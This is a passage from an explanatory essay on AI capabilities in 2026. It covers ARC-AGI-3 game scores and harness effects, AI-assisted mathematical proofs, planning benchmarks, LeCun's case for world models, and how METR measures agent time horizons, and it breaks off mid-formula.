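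ARC Prize describes the puzzles as fully solvable by people, meaning that at least two people solved each one, but human volunteers solved 66% of the grids they attempted across all the tests. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at 50 cents per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

### Games without instructions

The third test replaces the puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them, 110 of which are private. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The instructions tell it only that it is playing a game and should win. They don't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

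A player therefore has to experiment. Pressing a key may move an object, rotate it or do nothing, and touching another object may open a path or take away a life. The player has to work out the rules from these results, guess which situation ends the level and plan how to reach it. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

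The paper calls one of the abilities tested "goal-setting", but the goal is already set in the game's code and the player only has to discover it. Discovering a goal is harder than following instructions, but it doesn't require the player to decide what is worth doing.

The scoring measures how quickly the player learns. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. The baseline is roughly the median among people who finished the level on their first encounter with the game. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If it needs 50, it gets 4%, and the test stops it soon after that. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. In a five-level game, the fifth level counts five times as much as the first.

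This formula makes weak performance look even weaker. A model that completed only the first of five levels in every game would score 6.7% if it used as many actions as the human baseline, but only 0.27% if it used five times as many. The best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, so the models may have completed some early levels very slowly, but they clearly weren't learning the games as people do.

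The human standard is also stricter than it may appear. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

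The following scores come from ARC Prize's tests on the set of private games that it uses for commercial models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
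| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Chollet had expected a frontier model to reach the top of the scale in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted the test. In a September comment that a user quoted on Hacker News, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and would surprise a lot of people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines how the model played. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. In a separate trial, the researchers let it run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

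This is strong evidence against the claim that such systems can only look up programs they already hold. The parts were surely familiar, since route-finding is a standard programming exercise, but the model combined them to fit rules it had just discovered. Chollet himself considers that kind of recombination half of intelligence and says fixed networks lack it.

Astra also needed little practice. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a model either failed to understand a game or played it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

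Counting actions leaves out money, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the cost fell to about $75. Action counts also leave out what a player learned beforehand. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge and experience into account, and a language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens. People have years of childhood experience and a brain shaped by evolution, so nobody has a neutral way to compare the two. The result shows that Astra learns a new game in few moves, but not that it acquired this ability as efficiently as people did.

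### What the gap between setups means

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI announced an era of AGI based on the 99.9% score, although the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. The two runs used identical weights but differed in what the model could remember.

OpenAI had investigated this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored unexpectedly low. After every move, the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and its short notes on them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories instead of deleting the oldest part, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth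 as much.

ARC Prize reports that on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with it set to low. This odd result fits the explanation above, because a model that cannot reason privately may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the software keeps. With the adapted setup, the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level.

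The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his response to OpenAI, rejected the use of software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports them along with the cost.

Experiments from the benchmark's launch show why he objects to the first kind. Researchers at Duke University designed software around a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill was in the software and did not transfer to the second game. The same concern applies to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, in which Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the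 game, and use it to plan. Their score of about 99% is on public games, which the designers of any such system can study.

The adapted setup contains no strategy for the games, so its scores are the better measure of whether these models can solve unfamiliar ones. The standard setup also tests whether a model can decide what to write down for later use, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. But a person who lost all unwritten thoughts after each move would also play badly, so the gap between the two setups mainly reflects a weakness in keeping new information, and only indirectly one in reasoning.

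### Whether reasoning is still tied to knowledge

Before these results, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI reasoning remains tied to what a model knows. They say current methods can reliably automate a kind of task if the pretraining text covers the subject well enough and there is a way to check the answers. They consider human reasoning free of such limits.

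Models receive the grids in ARC Prize's puzzles as numbers. ARC Prize's instructions to Gemini 3 Deep Think did not mention the test or say which number stood for which color, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the test's color code. It had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successes. The private puzzles are then no longer very new to the model, even if nobody has leaked them.

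The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to prevent this. That makes narrow preparation less useful, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of other games that come without instructions. A perfect score cannot show how much of this training Astra had. But working out unfamiliar games is arguably a general skill, even when it comes from extensive practice, and a person who had it would get credit for it.

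The contrast with people seems overstated. A chess master reasons far better about chess than about contract law. In the MemoReason experiment, the best model was only slightly less accurate on fictitious articles than on real ones.

The 2025 competition also produced evidence that puzzle-solving needs very little stored knowledge. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, about a thousandth as many as a small language model. It repeatedly revises a draft answer, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where o3 scored 3%. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It starts from random weights on each puzzle and looks for the shortest description of the examples, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. These results show that some abstract reasoning can exist without a store of facts, as the proposals for separating the two assume. However, these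 networks can do nothing except solve such puzzles, so they are not a model for general intelligence.

### Why models had discovered nothing

Chollet's puzzles are new to the solver but not to the person who designed them. In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about problems that are new to everyone. Patel said that models had memorized much of what people have written but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much medicine would notice that two separate findings pointed to a cure.

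One answer, from Chollet's argument, is that models store ideas but cannot recombine them. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that people also miss most of the connections among things they know. Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), thought the problem was that a model does nothing between questions, while people's minds wander. He proposed a program that would repeatedly pick two stored ideas, have the model look for links between them, and save the interesting links.

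These replies lead to different predictions about setting models to work on an open problem. Doing so should help if models merely lack the occasion to recombine ideas, but not if they are unable to.

### The mathematical results of 2026

It helped a great deal. By July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and links. It says that if no single link is essential to holding a network together, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. Several more famous problems followed within months:

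- The local smoothing conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it in October, and a day later there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI published both, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which people had managed in three dimensions only the year before.
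- The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. People used AI to prove it in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) mentions, without discussing it, the announcement of a Lean proof obtained with Claude.
- The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November, using an unreleased Anthropic model.
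- The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample that an internal model had found, so the answer is no. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

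Nobody had written down these solutions, so the models cannot have retrieved them. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture gives some idea of how people and machines divided the work. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer some yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Earlier researchers had shown that a quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the data, with a low degree if the computer looks only a few times.

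Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, at least one piece of data must have a noticeable effect on it. If so, an ordinary computer could look up that piece, fill in its value and repeat this with the simpler polynomial that remains. After looking up a manageable number of pieces, it could predict the quantum computer's answer for most inputs.

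People had therefore chosen the question, translated it into algebra and worked out what would follow from a proof, but they had not found a proof. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found one on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

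Such a proof may only combine known techniques, as most human proofs do. But finding a combination that experts had missed for years is what Patel said models could not do, and Chollet treats recombining old ideas as the essence of intelligence. The lack of new techniques would be an objection only to a claim that models have invented whole new branches of mathematics.

The results answer only part of Patel's question. His imagined doctor notices a cure without anyone asking about it, whereas the systems of 2026 worked on problems that people had posed, often decades earlier, and already considered important. The results fit Branwen's explanation better than Chollet's, because the models could connect ideas once someone gave them a problem that required it. They don't show how often the models would find connections without being told to look for them.

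### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of invention that goes beyond solving a given problem. A developer would train a model only on text from before Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, then see whether it could arrive at the theory. With no stated conjecture to prove, Einstein had to decide that gravity needed a new explanation and find the right concepts for it, including the idea that matter curves space and time.

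The test would be hard to run. A scanned book from 1900 may have a modern preface, and a few such pages could reveal the answer. The researchers know the theory, so they could easily steer the model toward it through their choice of questions. There is also much less text from that period. Pretraining teaches reasoning slowly, so a model trained on old books might fail only because it had too little text to learn to reason.

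Success would be far more informative, and researchers could recognize it. Astronomers already knew before 1915 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein calculated that his theory accounted for the difference. A model could do the same calculation, which would provide a partial check on its answer.

Recent models have made progress on smaller questions in physics. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open theoretical problems, one of them about a change of state involving black holes, and worked largely by itself on one of the two. Both problems fall within existing theories, so they resemble the mathematical results more than Einstein's work.

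### Fields where nobody can check the answer

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a model can try thousands of approaches and a program can reject every one that fails. Checking has also become much easier. Mowshowitz reports that a team of 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours. The games in ARC-AGI-3 likewise have fixed rules and definite endings. For that reason, ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI and is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation next.

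In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus calls the model impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic descriptions of a game, an approach he has long recommended. But he suspects it will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and will do best where answers can be verified.

Test results from the autumn partly support him. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work, Astra scored 8.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%. The two tests may simply differ in difficulty, so comparing models is more informative. Fable 5.2 is stronger than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 on most difficult technical tasks, but Opus kept a slight lead on two tests in which a judge rates a finished piece of work, such as a business document. On two medical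 tests, Fable scored a little lower than the best earlier Claude model, although Anthropic attributes one of those declines to chance.

Users noticed something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra. The media company Every tried it on coding, design and writing, and called it a step back for writing. That same month, the model got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Some mathematicians and programmers who gave it very hard problems were delighted.

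Some skill does carry over to new tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who tests new models on practical work, describes telling Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell park and water equipment. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to find projects that would soon need suppliers. The plan sounds sensible, and no one had trained the model on that particular task. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, with gaps that are harder to describe than the simple errors and hallucinations of earlier models.

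But a sensible plan may not make money. Mollick would need a year of sales to find out whether the newsletter was a good idea, and even then he could not tell how the other 21 would have done.

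## How models plan, and the case for world models

To choose among business ideas or plan anything else, a person or machine must predict where each step will lead. Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot make these predictions, so no amount of training on text will teach them to plan. Recent tests contradict part of this argument, but mostly on problems whose rules someone can write down in full.

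### The parts of a plan

A planning problem has a starting state, a set of possible actions, a way to predict each action's result, and a goal. Planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can pick up a block from the table, put one on the table, stack one on another block, or unstack one. It holds one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top.

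Suppose block A is on D, D is on B, and C is alone on the table. The goal is to have D on C and B on A. The hand can start by unstacking A or picking up C. Picking up C doesn't help, because D has to go on C and is still under A.

After unstacking A, the hand can put it on the table, on C or back on D. Putting A on C is legal, but A would then cover C, where D has to go. A planner that predicts this state will put A on the table instead. It then unstacks D, stacks it on C, picks up B and stacks it on A. The plan has six actions, the fewest possible, because three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

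Four blocks can form only 73 arrangements, so a program could check them all. Ten blocks can form almost 59 million, so a program needs a good way to decide which sequences of moves to try first.

A language model may recall a method that always works, such as putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. In the example, this takes eight actions instead of six but requires no search. A model can also search in its written reasoning, noting the state after each move and backing up when a move gets in the way. Or it can translate the problem into a formal language and run a planning program on it. We can't tell from a correct plan alone which of these a model did.

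### Whether models only retrieved plans

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University created a test called PlanBench in 2022. Its main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. To check for recall, the group disguised the words without changing the logic, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives these results for models that saw no solved example:

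| System | Ordinary words | Disguised words | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward, a planning program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Disguising the names shouldn't much affect a system that works out each action's result from the rules, but a system that retrieves plans from similar text will fail if the disguise hides the similarity. Kambhampati's group concluded that ordinary language models were "approximate retrievers". When the researchers told GPT-4 what each disguised word stood for, it still solved only 10% of the disguised problems, compared with about a third of the ordinary ones.

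The group called OpenAI's o1 an "approximate reasoner" instead. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions. It also produced full plans for 54 of 100 problems that had no solution. It took 40 seconds per problem, compared with about a quarter of a second for the classical planner Fast Downward.

The group therefore recommended pairing a model with a program that checks its plans. Checking a plan only requires applying its actions in order, which is much easier than finding a plan. If the checker finds a mistake, the model tries again. Earlier models reached 82% on part of the blocks test this way, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that a checker improved o1's results too.

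### What newer models can plan

Disguising the words has much less effect on the strongest recent models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares models with planning programs on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including delivering packages, pushing crates through a maze and rearranging up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and each planning program had 30 minutes per task.

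| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's reasoning showed that it recognized four of the eight kinds of task despite the scrambled names, so memory may have helped with those. On the other four, it solved 141 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with scrambled ones, which is hard to explain by retrieval of plans from similar text.

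Gemini's results were uneven, though. It solved all 45 tasks of one kind but only 16 of the 45 involving planetary rovers, where one planning program solved 34. The planning programs also run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while the models need clusters of specialized chips.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) looked at how Gemini 3 Pro finds its plans. In one problem, the model had to put block 3, which was under seven others, on block 16, which was under three. Clearing both takes 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 = 20 actions, and moving block 3 takes two more. A summary of the model's reasoning shows it listing the blocks above each target and then removing them in order. Across the problems it solved, the model wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for every action in the shortest plan, as one would expect if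 it worked through the actions one at a time.

Bohnet and colleagues say Gemini closely follows the theoretical optimum, sometimes with more than 100 target blocks. But in most of their problems, no tower held more than one target, so Gemini could clear each tower separately without comparing different orders. When towers held two targets each, it still found a valid plan for about 58% of the problems, but the shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21%. Gemini therefore seems better at predicting the results of actions than at searching among alternatives. The planning programs it outperformed had only 60 seconds per problem.

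*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025; latest runs June to September 2026) reports less favorable results. Only 54% of Claude Opus 4.8's plans were valid, compared with 52% of GPT-6 Sol's and 46% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. These figures exclude failed runs, which made up about a third of the total across all eight models. More than half of the invalid plans broke a rule with their first action.

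Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 68% of Corrêa's tasks, which were generally much harder, so a lack of planning ability cannot be the whole explanation. The form of the question probably matters a good deal. Averaged over the eight models, 58% of plans were valid when the problem was in a formal planning language, but only 16% when it was in English without a solved example. A formal description specifies exactly when each action is allowed. Gemma 4 26B, for instance, used "pick up" for a block that was on another block, when the correct action was "unstack". Poor performance on problems in English is still a practical weakness, because most people describe their problems that way.

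### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, drew wide press coverage by claiming that the accuracy of models trained to reason collapses on harder puzzles. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

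Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, but the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond about eight disks. As they approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. They did even worse on a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

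Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the researchers had counted some impossible river puzzles as failures, since six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats. Lawsen also pointed out that models can write only a limited number of tokens. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can list the moves for at most 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models wrote one that solved 15 disks, although he ran only a few trials.

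The revised Apple paper leaves out the impossible crossings and towers of more than 12 disks. It also answers the objection about length, since with eight disks the first mistake came around move 40 of 255, long before a model ran out of room. Lawsen's program is also weak evidence of planning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models could have recalled the solution.

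Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that each side was partly right. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at about eight disks when they asked it for only a few moves at a time. On river puzzles that had a solution, it got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat but struggled to get four or five pairs across in a three-seat boat. The smaller puzzle requires more search because very few sequences work with three seats, whereas with four the same few crossings can be repeated until everyone is across.

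The Tower of Hanoi requires almost no search once a player knows the method, so it mainly tests whether a model can follow a procedure without making mistakes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse to small random errors that build up. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would finish five disks about 73% of the time but eight disks only 8% of the time. However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, since Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after more than 100 moves with ten.

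Software around a model can make up for such errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake by splitting the work among many small model calls. The system was carrying out a known method, so the result doesn't show that it could devise one.

Newer models still fail on long problems when they have to work through every step without tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved only three of 100 circuit puzzles at a depth of 127 steps. On still deeper puzzles, a tool for running code raised accuracy from 1% to 88%. The Apple researchers reply that tools improve the answers without improving the reasoning. That distinction matters for understanding what a network can do by itself, but someone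 who needs a working plan has little reason to take the tools away.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model can also plan without writing anything down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the network already contained patterns of activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit", and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit".

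The researchers then changed this activity to test whether it affected the writing. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and picked the earlier words to lead to it, although its training consisted largely of predicting one token at a time. A line of verse requires only a very short plan, and this experiment doesn't show how far ahead larger models can plan.

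### Why LeCun thinks text is not enough

LeCun's objection concerns situations that don't come with complete rules. A person carrying a full cup across a room relies on a sense of what will happen if the cup tilts, not on a list of permitted actions. LeCun thinks that to act intelligently, a system needs a world model, which is an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions. He told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of making such predictions. He makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where he thinks the work is mostly manipulating symbols.

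Yann LeCun argues that text carries too little information about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals through about a million nerve fibers. LeCun estimates that each fiber carries about one byte per second, so the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. That is about as much data as all the text used to pretrain a large language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

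This comparison counts raw data, most of which is repetitive because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. LeCun agrees but thinks a child still learns about gravity and motion from the repetition. Children born blind learn how objects behave without any of this visual data. The calculation makes it plausible that text leaves out a great deal, but cannot show how much of that a machine needs.

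The obvious remedy seems to be training on video, which LeCun says he failed at for about ten years because he tried to predict every pixel. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on its end, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A model that must predict a single image of the result does best by averaging all the possibilities, which produces a blur. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes his solution, which is to predict an abstract description of the scene that omits unpredictable details.

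### How a joint-embedding model learns and plans

LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a vector that represents something, such as part of a video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version that Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Training works as follows:

1. The program hides parts of a video clip.
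2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the vectors for the hidden parts.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder looks at the complete clip and produces the target vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

The system does not have to generate the hidden pixels, so the encoder can leave out which way the pen falls. But the encoder could also give every scene the same vector, which would make prediction easy and useless. To help prevent this, the targets come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly.

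A model trained this way can predict how a scene will continue, but not how an action would change it. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, together with the arms' movements. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system then looks for the movements a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ that minimize

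distance = ‖P(z₀, a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ) − z_goal‖.

Here z₀ is the vector for the current camera image, z_goal is the vector for the picture of the goal, and P is the predictor's estimate of the vector after all the movements. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new image, and the system plans again. The process is the same as in Blocksworld, except that the system learned from video to predict the results of actions instead of being given the rules.

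The robot arms picked up and moved objects in two laboratories without any training on those tasks. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% with unfamiliar objects. For these tasks, people also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, such as the arm holding the object, so the system did not break the job into stages by itself. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also reports a test in which the model predicted what a person in a kitchen would do next. Its recall was 39.7% with five guesses allowed, a leading result when the model came out.

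LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to develop this approach. He warned in *The New York Times* that the industry's focus on language models was leading to a "dead end" (NYU Courant, January 2026). He has since said that AMI's video models can detect physically impossible events. Detecting them requires some prediction, but much less than choosing actions does. The company is aiming first at industrial uses, such as controlling factories and engines, along with robotics and health care.

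### World models inside language models

Predicting text may teach a network to represent the world the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by training a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to make legal moves. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal vectors. When they altered those vectors to change a piece, the network's moves changed to fit the new position, which showed that it was using a model of the board and not just recalling common sequences.

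Such models can be badly flawed even when their predictions look good. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It gave valid routes almost every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers introduced detours, its accuracy fell sharply. Planning requires predicting what will happen off the usual route, so good predictions on familiar routes are not enough.

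Large models can also build a world model while they work, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a program to predict the guards' patrols in an ARC-AGI-3 game. Chess-like games and grids are far simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen, but these results contradict LeCun's statement that language models are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of actions.

Other developers have had more success with pixels than LeCun expected. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world frame by frame while a user moves through it. The robotics company 1X trains a model on internet video to predict what should happen next, and a second model turns the prediction into robot movements. These systems can avoid the blurry average by picking one of the possible futures. In a game or a training simulation, the pen can fall either way as long as the result is plausible. But LeCun may still be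 right that abstract predictions take less compute and are more reliable for controlling a robot.

### LeCun's predictions so far

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, because he believed no text explained something everyone already knows. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text could correctly say what would happen to the object. His broader claim that language models cannot search for an answer has also proved wrong, at least for models that reason in writing. He calls such reasoning a very inefficient substitute for searching a world model. Measurements support him on this point, since planning programs solve many of the same problems with a tiny fraction of the computation.

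Agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard without anticipating what a change to the code will break. This only partly counts against his warning that nobody can build reliable agents from such models, because he had made an exception for coding and the agents can run their code to see what happens.

His claims about the physical world have held up much better. In the summer of 2026, he told an audience in Paris that there were still no domestic robots, no cars that could drive themselves anywhere a person can, and no machine with the physical abilities of a house cat. Robotaxis carry passengers in some cities, but only in areas and conditions their operators have chosen. No robot can yet take over ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home.

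That doesn't prove that joint-embedding models are the answer. Robots also lack training data. The best recordings come from skilled people operating robots by remote control, so the number of robots and operators limits how much a company can collect. Skills learned on one robot arm often need considerable adjustment to work on another. LeCun's approach might ease both problems by learning most of its physics from ordinary video, but V-JEPA 2 still needed people to supply intermediate goals when it moved a cup across a table.

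## Acting for long periods and without instructions

Unlike V-JEPA 2, language-model agents work out the stages of a task for themselves, but somebody still tells them what to achieve in nearly every case. "Acting without instructions" can therefore mean three quite different things:

- Carrying out a long task with a set goal. An engineer asks an agent to translate a large program into another programming language, so that it passes the same tests as before.
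- Working out what a vague goal requires. A manager tells the agent to make the program easier for new customers. The agent has to find out where customers get stuck, decide which problems matter and judge when the result is good enough.
- Choosing a worthwhile goal. Nobody asks for anything. The agent notices that the company has never tested its backups and decides that this deserves a week of work.

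Most of the evidence concerns long tasks with a set goal, because a program can score them. Researchers have only recently measured how well AI systems pursue vague goals, and they have hardly measured how these systems choose goals.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step, whatever happened at the other steps. Its chance of completing n steps is then

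(1 − e)^n.

If a single error means failure, a system with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. LeCun used this argument in 2023 talks against models that write one token at a time. Every token brings some risk of leaving the path to a correct answer, so he expected long answers almost always to go wrong.

The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. But an agent that runs its code can read the error message and fix the problem. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the share of steps with a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time.

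| Steps with an uncorrected error | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with an error rate of e per step has an even chance of completing about 0.69 / e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though it would look like a small gain on an ordinary test. This is one reason the length of tasks agents can handle has grown so fast.

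An agent has to notice an error before it can correct it. Noticing it is easy when a test fails but much harder when the agent has misunderstood what the customer wanted, because the code may still run perfectly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

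1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. For a few tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had.
3. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
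4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

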